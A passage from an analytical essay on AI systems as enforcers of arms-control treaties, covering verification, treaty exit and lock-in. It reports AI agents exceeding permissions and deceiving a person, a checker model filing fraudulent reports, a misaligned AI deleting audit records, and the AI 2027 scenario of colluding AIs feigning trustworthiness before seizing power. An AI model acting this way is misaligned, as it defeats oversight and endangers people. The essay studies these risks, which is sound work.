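| Limited execution | Applies a small, reversible penalty | Whether the penalty works and both sides can still stop it |

Parallel running would provide most of the record, but real violations are rare, so years could pass without one. D and R could add test cases by secretly staging mock violations on their own territory. If the machine detected all 30 of 30, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 mock violations without a miss. Similarly, if it raised no false alarms at 3,000 innocent sites, its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as one per thousand, which would mean ten false alarms in a country with 10,000 innocent sites.

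The human inspectors would also provide a check on the machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three don't need a trusted machine and could start first. People will probably be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress. All six together would be harder to evade than any one alone, if their weaknesses really are independent.

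The first three stages would hardly change the balance of military power, so R would have little reason to attack the project during them. The danger of an attack returns when the machine starts to carry out penalties. The first penalties might be small, such as seizing a modest deposit or pausing some chips for a week. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic way to do this, in which several key-holders must act together to issue the licences that chips need to run. If all must agree, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by withholding consent, but if a majority is enough, a state can be outvoted. Baruch and Gromyko argued over much the same choice in 1946.

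A good record would lower R's suspicion that the machine secretly served D, but only as far as the record was relevant. A machine that ruled fairly on late reports might rule unfairly when its verdict could decide a war. R might also save its best forgery for the case that mattered most, and D might do the same with its best hidden influence over the machine.

### Buying time: AI 2040

These stages could take a decade, and an AI race might not allow that much time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

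*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions". They spend the following decade working out how to align AI with human intentions, spreading the technology's power widely, and keeping the arrangement reversible. Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that lets research on aligning and controlling AI continue.

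Plan A helps with the trust problem mainly through its order of events. *Freeing Thucydides* relies on an armed AI to make the deal credible. Plan A begins with verification between governments and puts the alignment research before superintelligence, so states could postpone any decision to give a machine authority until they had better ways to examine it. Reversibility would also give R less reason to fear the early steps. But the deal would have to survive for ten years without the impartial enforcer that was supposed to solve the commitment problem.

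The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that good verification does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, or who inspects facilities with military links. He argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

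Friedman's objection resembles the dispute over sequence that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. It also applies to the machine, because the knowledge China would need to judge a shared model would erode the American lead. Shulman saw this difficulty in building trust while one country is far ahead. Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's notes for a podcast with him.

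### The talks that exist

The starting point is much more modest than a machine both rivals trust. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

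Both arrangements let governments talk, but neither gives one government a right to check anything in the other's data centres. The incident channel could still help a later verifier. Cankaya's scheme needs an agreed procedure for deciding whether a failed check was an accident, and officials who had already explained real incidents to each other would have some practice at making that judgement.

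In the most specific earlier understanding between the two governments, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A shared AI verifier would be compatible with that, but an AI enforcer with its own nuclear weapons would not.

Technical cooperation could begin without a treaty. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments track AI chips, give academics opportunities to discuss verification across borders, and keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections would expose less military information. American and Chinese engineers could also build a simple network monitor together, exchange copies, and try to break them. The joint Soviet and American measurements at nuclear test sites in 1988 are a precedent.

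## Misaligned, compromised and captured enforcers

Suppose D and R complete every stage of testing and give a shared machine the authority to penalise either of them. The machine could still fail in three ways. A misaligned enforcer pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A compromised enforcer is one that an attacker has secretly altered. A captured enforcer serves one party or faction, which steers it through its governing body.

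R may not be able to tell whether the machine is misaligned, compromised or captured, since any of these failures could lead it to falsely accuse R. R would need to know which failure had occurred, because the remedies differ.

| | Misaligned | Compromised | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Flawed training | An attacker's secret change | One side's hold on updates, appointments, money, data or definitions |
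| Who gains | Neither state | The attacker | Whoever controls the governing body |
| Warning signs | The machine oversteps its authority in small matters, or behaves differently when nobody is checking | Unexplained changes to files, or verdicts that other evidence contradicts | A pattern in votes, staffing and budgets |
| Remedy | A new model, trained by other methods | A clean copy, and a search for how the attacker got in | New rules for the governing body |

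Restoring a clean copy would repair a compromised machine but not a misaligned one, because the copy would be misaligned too. Better training would not help against capture, because a captured machine is following its instructions. R would blame one of these failures even if it were guilty, so D could not take R's complaint as proof that anything was wrong with the machine.

### Consensus-1

The best-known account of a misaligned treaty enforcer is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, which later wrote *AI 2040*. In the scenario, an American company trains its AI mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and partly to be honest. Except on a narrow range of claims that the company can check, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. The resulting AI has goals its makers never intended and can appear trustworthy. When the company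 asks it to design a successor, it designs one to serve its own goals. A Chinese company's AI becomes misaligned in a similar way.

In this scenario, D and R take the places of the United States and China. Each state's AI warns its generals that the other side is building terrible weapons, so both states arm. By 2029 both want to stop. Their AIs propose that a single new system, Consensus-1, replace them both and work for both countries to flourish. They design it together, and international monitors watch as it replaces the old systems.

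The monitors can confirm that the approved model is running, but that model, Consensus-1, serves neither state. It is a real compromise between the two misaligned AIs. People trust it more with each uneventful week while it waits for its opportunity, and in 2030 in the scenario it kills almost everyone.

*AI 2027* also explains why a design like this might appeal to governments. If people learned to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they wanted, they could give it the goal of upholding a treaty. It could then replace each side's systems in steps. A state that defected when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its rival's. Once most of a country's machines were bound by the treaty, they would also search for its hidden data centres. The scenario says that setting an AI's goals this precisely is impossible today. The same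 arrangement would trap a state that discovered halfway through that the new system was misaligned.

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the story, three AIs design Consensus-1. Two of them are misaligned and the third is loyal to the United States. Consensus-1 faithfully enforces both a public arms control treaty and a private deal that divides outer space among the three AIs. A few senior American officials know about the private deal, but China's leaders do not. D and R could watch such a machine enforce every clause of their treaty for decades without learning that it also served another purpose.

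The variation also casts doubt on Shulman's suggestion that rivals' AIs could cross-examine each other. In it, the US government orders two AIs to audit each other, and the misaligned one deletes incriminating records and draws attention to the other's most suspicious moments. Human experts find the results ambiguous.

Both stories come from one small group, and they show how this failure could unfold but not how likely it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, thought the events of the second were "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". Both also assume that AIs can hide long-term goals for years. The evidence from 2026 concerns the simpler question of whether AI agents stay within the authority people give them.

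### How AI agents behaved in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case an agent tried to deceive a person into approving harmful code, but the person refused. The agents had not been told to deceive anyone and did so to complete their task.

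AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but in others the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed. AISI found no resulting harm and could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real. It concluded that several cases came close to causing serious harm, and that human vigilance had done more than any technical barrier to prevent it.

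OpenAI has been publishing reports of incidents involving its AI agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure rules in September. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two of the latest cases critical but had not found or disclosed them for months. By then OpenAI's list had 19 incidents (Financiarul, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, 2026). Agents had used data and systems without permission, and in some cases a model wrote notes questioning whether this was ethical, then carried on.

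Two of these incidents involved machine verifiers. In one, a second AI model that OpenAI had assigned to check the agent's work did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. In the other, on 6 October, the checker itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results.

According to Financiarul, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, hypothesizes that an earlier OpenAI incident happened because a scoring program failed to notice cheating and rewarded it, making the agent more likely to cheat again. The proposed cause resembles the first error in *AI 2027*, but nobody has confirmed it.

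None of these reports shows an agent pursuing a secret long-term plan, so they are weak evidence for anything like Consensus-1. They are better evidence for a smaller failure, in which an enforcer breaks its limits while trying to do its job. Suppose the shared enforcer has to find out whether R has a secret laboratory. It searches every site the treaty allows and finds nothing. It then breaks into R's hospital records, which the treaty puts off limits, to look for workers hurt in a laboratory accident. R discovers the intrusion months later and concludes that D is using the machine to spy. R expels the machine, D takes the expulsion as a sign of guilt, and the treaty collapses.

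### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated international crises, though the early studies are now mostly of historical interest. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes one in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude-2, all escalated conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear use. In a later study of twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3.5, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with more reasoning ability behaved no better.

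In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing an attack. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

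Adding a time limit took GPT-5.2 from winning none of its games to winning 75%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from winning every game to winning a third. An enforcer would face a deadline in a breakout, so D and R could test a machine for years in calm conditions and still not know how it would act if R were a month away from having the weapon. However, Payne's models were each trying to win for one side, which is very different from upholding a treaty between two.

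*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to impartiality. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying which country the model was advising and asking every question five times. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions about escalation. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although nearly all of these recommendations were for threats.

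Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser may be right to consider them. For example, some answers cited China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This defence would not work for a treaty judge, which has to be impartial. D and R could run a judge many times and take its most common verdict, but this would remove only random variation, not a consistent tilt against one country.

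The language an AI enforcer works in could also affect its decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same nuclear launch decision, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

These studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, and only as leaders or advisers, so they don't directly measure how a current model would perform as a treaty enforcer. They do suggest that testers should repeat each case, add time pressure and change the countries involved before trusting a model's answer.

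### A compromised enforcer

Theoretical work suggests that an attacker could alter an AI model in ways that no practical inspection would find.

Suppose a third state, X, would benefit if D and R weakened each other. X's agents alter the shared model before D and R record its fingerprint. Both governments later confirm that every installed copy matches the approved version, which already contains the alteration. The enforcer works well for eight years. Then, during a border dispute, it falsely reports that R has started to build the weapon and supplies convincing evidence. D attacks while it still has the advantage.

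D could have caught the error if it had another source to compare with the report. Suppose each state ran its own verifier, and X had an independent 2% chance each year of corrupting each one. Both would be corrupt in the same year only 0.04% of the time. The chance that at least one was corrupt would be nearly 4%, higher than for a single verifier, but the two would then probably disagree and people would investigate. If D and R shared one verifier, there would be a 2% chance each year of a false report with nothing to contradict it.

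A shared enforcer is a single point of failure and a more valuable target than one serving a single state. One successful attack deceives both states, which may have cut back their own intelligence services or weapons because they relied on the enforcer.

People might also receive false reassurance after the attack. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman points out that the software that trains, monitors and inspects an AI also runs on computers. An AI that took over those computers could keep sending its supervisors good news. A human attacker could do the same, so at least some of the checks should run on separate equipment.

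### A captured enforcer

An AI enforcer can be captured without any hidden change to the system. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026), an essay by a political economist, criticises the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can also rewrite it, the essay compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose enlightened policies did not bind his successors. It calls for outside bodies that the company cannot override. The same concern applies to a treaty enforcer, because whoever can rewrite its rules controls it, however fair the current rules are.

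Suppose D and R begin with equal votes on the enforcer's council and a neutral chair. Their first mistake is to treat software updates as routine maintenance and leave them to a technical committee. D has more of the best engineers, so its nationals fill most of the committee's posts. But even a small update can matter a great deal. Shulman noted in 2023 that a little extra training on conservative texts had reversed a language model's political leaning.

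The council then runs short of money, and D pays for a new data centre in return for the right to nominate the next chair. D's satellites supply most of the enforcer's images, so it has clearer images of R's territory than of D's. Finally the council votes, with the chair on D's side, to clarify what counts as a weapons laboratory. The new definition covers a type of research centre that is common in R and almost unknown in D. The enforcer closes forty sites in R and none in D.

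This machine would pass the swap tests described earlier, since it would also have closed any such site in D, but the definition and the evidence are unfair. R could have seen each step coming, unlike an attack by X, but every step followed the rules. R must now either accept the closures or defy an enforcer that D effectively controls, and a government that foresaw this choice would not sign the agreement.

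Rules can make capture harder. The states could pay for the enforcer years in advance, divide appointments equally and require both governments to approve each new definition. But if both must approve every change, either can block the repair of a fault that favours it. Free Systems suggests that an outside board should be able to delay an AI company's releases by 90 days. A delay that long in updating D and R's enforcer would leave a known blind spot open for as long as R needed to build the weapon in the earlier example.

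### What the safeguards cost

D and R could limit the damage from all three failures by dividing the enforcer's power or giving it less. But each safeguard makes enforcement less certain, and the states' promises were credible because enforcement was certain.

The parties to an agreement could use three independent enforcers and require two to agree before any action. If each enforcer had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and people repaired any failure within the year, the chance of two failing together would be about 0.03% a year, or about 1.5% over fifty years. But the three might share training data, suppliers or a common flaw. If one failure in five came from a cause that affected all three, the fifty-year chance would be about 10%.

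Shulman warns that using AIs to police one another fails if they all want the same takeover and act together. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, an AI colludes with the successor it is supposed to monitor. If three enforcers voted and D and R had each built one, the third would have the deciding vote, and both states would have to trust whoever built it. If the enforcers had weapons, each would also have to accept losing a vote, which is a separate commitment problem.

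An enforcer with a narrow mandate, such as only locking chips, would be easier to audit than one charged with keeping the peace, and could do less harm if it were faulty. Shulman observes that it is much easier to verify whether an AI follows a rule about a particular action, such as not lying, than whether it is pursuing a good outcome for society. But D and R would have to trust each other about everything outside the mandate, including weapons work that needs no such chips. The limits would also have to be physical. AISI concluded from its incident that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

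An enforcer with no forces of its own could not seize power as Consensus-1 does, at least without help. It would have to rely on governments to act against a violator, so it would have the weakness that Iklé described. Its lack of forces would also be a weaker safeguard if states automated their armies. Shulman argues that rulers have usually depended on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their own people, whereas an automated army might obey whoever controlled its software.

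A human veto would let officials stop a wrongful penalty, as a human reviewer stopped the worst of the AISI agents. But if each state had a veto, it could block its own punishment, which was Baruch's objection in 1946. A neutral panel would be better, but it would take time and could become too afraid to act. Its review might also become a formality, as in *AI 2027*, where the AI still needs permission for major decisions but officials almost always accept its advice. And a veto cannot help when a compromised enforcer does not report a real violation, because the panel has nothing to review.

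Finally, the states could keep enough weapons to resist the enforcer if it went wrong. Those weapons would also help a guilty state resist a fair penalty. D would again have to worry about how R might use them. If the weapons were nuclear, a serious dispute could bring back the crises that Schelling feared.

The earlier deterrence formula shows how these safeguards together weaken deterrence. Suppose the verifier never misses a violation, and cheating is worth G to R. If a response is certain, any penalty above G deters R. If a human panel wrongly blocks one justified response in five, the penalty has to exceed 1.25G. If R's remaining weapons also give it a 30% chance of fighting off the penalty, the threshold rises to about 1.8G. If, in addition, the enforcer has no forces and governments carry out its requests only half the time, the threshold is about 3.6G. It was 5G for governments acting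 alone and responding to one violation in five. An enforcer with every safeguard might therefore be only a modest improvement over governments acting alone.

### Fifty years with an enforcer, and without one

Small yearly risks add up over the life of a treaty. Nobody knows how likely an enforcer is to fail, but if it had a 1% chance of serious failure each year, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 5%.

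The calculation assumes a new risk each year. This fits compromise and capture, since each attack, update or appointment is another chance for them to happen. It fits misalignment less well, because a machine with the wrong goals has them from the day it starts. If it is also patient, decades of good behaviour are weak evidence of what it will do later.

A world without an enforcer is dangerous too. Jensen and colleagues cite the UN disarmament chief's 2023 warning to the Security Council that a nuclear attack was more likely than at any time since the Cold War. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has since expired.

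Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic war between D and R is 2% without an enforcer, or about 64% over fifty years. Suppose an enforcer would cut the yearly risk to 0.5% but add a 1% yearly risk of its own failure. The combined risk over fifty years would be about 53%. The enforcer would be worth having if the two disasters were equally bad, but not if its failure were more than one and a half times as bad as the war. If the yearly risk of war without an enforcer were only 1%, the enforcer would make things worse even if the two disasters were equally bad.

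The harm from a failure would depend mostly on what the machine can do. A captured enforcer that unfairly closes laboratories does far less harm than a war, but a compromised one that falsely reports a breakout might cause a war. The worst outcome, a permanent ruler that nobody can correct, requires a machine that has overwhelming power of its own or has taken over the systems both states depend on.

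Consensus-1 is weaker evidence against treaty enforcement than it first appears, because the two states in *AI 2027* had lost control of their own AIs before they signed the treaty. Rejecting it would have left them with two misaligned superintelligences instead of one. The story is mainly an argument against building systems that nobody can align, and it shows little about the danger of a lock on a chip.

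Enforcing a treaty without a trusted AI also has drawbacks. In the 2026 variation, states must enforce theirs for months before Consensus-1 is ready. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden laboratories using surveillance described in the scenario as "stifling, but bearable".

The risk also depends on how many failures people can correct. If they corrected nine out of ten in time, a 1% yearly risk would fall to 0.1%. To do that, they would have to notice failures much sooner than OpenAI noticed its incidents from June, and D and R would have to be able to agree to switch the enforcer off.

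## Ending or amending a machine-enforced agreement

If D and R can switch their enforcer off, they must also decide how easy that should be. Letting R cancel the agreement at will gives D little protection, because R can cancel as soon as it would gain from cheating. Making the agreement impossible to cancel protects D, but also makes every error in the text and every fault in the machine permanent. Most arms control treaties let their members leave fairly easily.

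### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the NPT, which ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* quotes in full, lets a member withdraw if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The member must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

North Korea accepted IAEA inspections in 1992 but was soon in dispute with the agency over what inspectors could see. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying that a military exercise threatened it and that the inspectors lacked objectivity. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but the dispute over access continued. The International Peace Institute (2010) recounts that the agency had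 removed its inspectors by March 1994, and that in May North Korea began unloading fuel from a reactor without them, although the agency had called their presence essential for working out the programme's history.

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next day. It argued that all but one day of the three-month notice period had already passed in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). It also said that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS 2003), but it tested one three years later. Most governments counted three new months, which ended on 10 April. The Security Council met the day before, but China had already held up a statement criticizing North Korea, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*.

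Leaving the treaty also ended the inspections, because North Korea's inspection agreement was to remain in force only while the country belonged to the NPT, as ASIL's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes. Park argues in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty still worked as a means of detection, because it exposed the violations and gave other governments grounds to respond. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it does not answer Iklé's question about what happens after detection.

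A machine enforcer could have kept North Korea's plants locked until the withdrawal notice period ended, but it would first have had to decide when that was. Article X has no rule on whether a suspended notice can resume ten years later.

### Changing the text

Amending the NPT takes a majority of its members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member that sits on the IAEA's board. Members have never amended the treaty, but they hold a review conference every five years to try to agree on how well it is working and what to do next. A final document needs unanimous approval, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that members last adopted one in 2010.

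The NPT review conference in May 2026 failed largely over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also broken down over regional disputes. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

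The NPT remains in force after these failures, although with less legitimacy. Governments can tolerate an outdated treaty partly because they apply it themselves and can overlook a clause that no longer makes sense. A machine would keep applying the clause until someone changed it.

### How AI could make an agreement permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. One example they give is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

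Their argument begins with how to preserve what a treaty's negotiators meant. The Bible's writers recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to ask how they would judge a dilemma created by new technology. An AI system could discuss many borderline cases with the negotiators and later estimate how they would have ruled on a new one. Digital copies of the system need not decay either. If each of 11 copies had an independent 1% chance of error at a given point, a majority would be wrong there less than once in two billion cases. If copies were kept on several continents, some would survive any local disaster.

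Even if an AI system's goal were stored perfectly, it could change as the system learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each hard case and tell it only what it needed to know. The institution could also give several copies the facts in different orders and have them compare their conclusions. Less experienced copies could question more experienced ones to check whether they had abandoned a rule that the original system treated as unbreakable.

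Past regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, soldiers changed sides or new technology favoured other ways of living. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could survive all of these if loyal AI systems did all the essential work and it had unchallenged military and economic power. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. Such an institution could solve commitment problems, they suggest, because states with different values could design AI systems around a compromise and give them the military power to enforce it.

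Finnveden and colleagues attach demanding conditions to this. AI must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and its developers must have solved alignment. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers must also agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider their arguments about storage and opponents solid, but they are less sure that AI goals would stay fixed, since they cannot rule out every possible cause of change.

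Even if storage works perfectly, it preserves mistakes along with good rules. Negotiators also often leave a clause vague because they disagree about it, so there is no shared intention to store. The AI system would have to invent one, or D and R would have to settle in advance every dispute that vague wording would have let them postpone.

Alignment is the most doubtful condition. Finnveden and colleagues think researchers could probably solve it with enough time, partly because they can test an AI system in many simulated situations and may learn to read its reasoning. They add that a weapons ban is a relatively forgiving goal, because the enforcer need not treat every borderline case as its creators would, provided it stops all flagrant violations and rarely interferes with normal life. This is plausible for nuclear explosions, but for D and R the borderline cases, such as a laboratory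 that could be making either a vaccine or a weapon, are the ones most likely to cause a crisis.

An institution that feared changes in its goals could also refuse to consider troublesome facts or arguments. In the extreme case, it could halt technological progress to keep unforeseen questions from coming up. Finnveden and colleagues describe this option without recommending it. A treaty enforcer that took it would be restricting the whole world to protect its reading of one ban.

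Fearon's analysis suggests that the great powers would bargain hardest over terms that could never change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that two countries could have an AGI enforce a treaty between them if each could verify that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot in both countries was aligned with it. This requires fewer countries to agree than a great-power agreement would, but far more inspection, and a few hidden robots might be enough to defeat it.

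Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would not rule forever, because it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also make an exception for aliens. D and R would need corrections much sooner.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting. It does not recommend making everything permanent. MacAskill likewise expects that two countries would find some enforced treaties worthwhile without making them last indefinitely.

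### A weapon invented after the text was written

Suppose D and R define their banned weapon by its main components. Fifteen years later, R's engineers achieve the same effect without using any of them.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over their 1972 treaty on missile defence. The treaty described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and it banned the development and testing of space-based systems. The Reagan administration wanted to develop lasers that could shoot down missiles from space, and in 1985 it announced a new reading, under which the ban on testing in space covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. Critics, including senior US senators, replied that the word "currently" showed that the treaty also covered future technology. The negotiators had foreseen the problem and had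 agreed in 1972 that the two governments would discuss specific limits if anyone created systems based on "other physical principles". The US government said it would keep to the stricter reading in practice, and in 1993 it formally returned to that reading.

A machine enforcer that read D and R's agreement literally would allow R's new weapon. R could predict this, and D could not call the machine biased. But the agreement's definition would also show R's engineers what to design around, and D would lose its protection just when R was about to gain an advantage. The same machine might also close a hospital laboratory for using a listed component.

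A machine that interpreted the ban by its purpose, as treaty-following agents might, would probably stop R. It would hold R to a rule that R's negotiators had never seen, after R had spent years on a project it believed was legal. Treaties tend to have several purposes. If this one was meant to preserve a balance as well as prevent breakout, the machine might decide that D's new missile defences also violated it, because they would make R's old weapons useless.

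The machine could instead refer the question to the two governments. Leaving such questions to governments has worked in at least one important case. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so it already covered the Novichok nerve agents, but they were missing from its list of chemicals that members must declare. Attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and in November 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the list.

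R would be less cooperative if it were about to deploy a weapon that D did not have. The outcome would then depend on which rule applied during the talks. If the weapon were legal until both governments agreed to ban it, R could deploy it and stall the talks. If it were illegal until both agreed to allow it, D could block any new technology in R by calling it a weapon. It might be fairer for the machine to halt this line of work in both countries for six months, after which the freeze would lapse unless a neutral panel extended it.

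The method Finnveden and colleagues propose for checking an AI system's judgement could help decide which cases to refer to the governments. If fresh copies of the machine reached the same verdict after being given the facts in different ways, the machine could act on it. If the copies disagreed, the governments would decide. D and R would still have to accept that copies of one system might all make the same mistake.

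### Designs between cancelling at will and never

In the two-period example, D needed 0.5 of the prize in the second period to prefer peace to war, but could expect at most 0.4 without an enforcer. If the guarantee has a chance x of lapsing before the second period, D needs a guaranteed share s large enough that s(1 − x) + 0.4x is at least 0.5. So s must be at least 0.525 if x is 20%, and at least 0.6 if x is 50%.

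Peace is therefore possible even if the guarantee might lapse, but R has to promise D more and would gain more by fighting. By the earlier calculation, the enforcer would need about 2.2 units of strength instead of 1.7 when x is 20%, and 4 units when x is 50%. If R can cancel at will, x is effectively 1, and no promised share will keep D from attacking.

| Design | Protection that D gives up | Mistakes that the states can correct |
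|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | All of it after the date | Any, but only when the term ends |
| Supermajority amendment | Whatever enough members vote to remove | Any that enough members recognise |
| Keys held by several parties | All of it whenever enough key-holders side with R | A faulty machine, quickly, but not a faulty text |
| Slow exit with long notice | All of it after the notice period | Any, but only by leaving, and only after the wait |

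A sunset date lets governments try out an arrangement before committing to it. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START ran for ten years, was extended for five, and has no successor. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that a call for talks on a successor disappeared from the NPT review conference's draft in May. D and R would both know when their ban expires, so they would start preparing for its end years ahead.

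Temporary arrangements can also become permanent. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, and so on. D and R might similarly keep renewing an enforcer because they had lost the ability to check on each other without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets no end date. Its restrictions are meant to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, but someone would have to judge when that condition was met.

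Amendment by supermajority requires more than two voters, because a vote between D and R alone is either unanimous or tied. Suppose the treaty has nine members, and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting a needed change and a 30% chance of supporting a harmful one. A simple majority would pass the needed change 98% of the time and the harmful one 10% of the time. If seven votes were required, the figures would be 74% and 0.4%. A unanimity rule would almost never pass the harmful change, but it would pass the needed one only 13% of the time. Real members vote in blocs, so a harmful change that suited one bloc would pass more often than in this example.

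Article XIV of MIRI's draft treaty on AI, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, would let the agency's staff change definitions and methods with a majority vote of its council, but would require a formal amendment to change the treaty's purposes or voting rules. The agency could then keep up with new technology, but a new definition can matter as much as a new purpose, as in the earlier example of capture, where D needed only to change the definition of a weapons laboratory.

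States can stop an enforcer faster with shutdown keys than by voting. D, R and a neutral state could each hold a key, with any two enough to stop the machine. R alone could not then switch it off before breaking the ban, and D alone could not keep a faulty machine running. If the locks on weapons factories stayed closed when the machine stopped, R would also gain little by persuading the neutral state to help stop it. The states could repair or replace the machine while the ban remained in force. This arrangement would not work for an enforcer that relied on armed force, since switching it off would remove the protection at once.

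A slow exit lets each state leave, but not by surprise. The notice period has to be longer than D would need to prepare a response, and inspections have to continue throughout it. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the missile defence treaty in 2002. *Article XV* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft copies the NPT's wording on supreme interests, but it also requires the departing state to help certify, during the notice period, that it will be unable to build the banned systems, which removes much of the reason to leave. However, if R gave a year's notice and was expected to overtake D afterwards, D would have a year in which to attack while R's factories were still locked.
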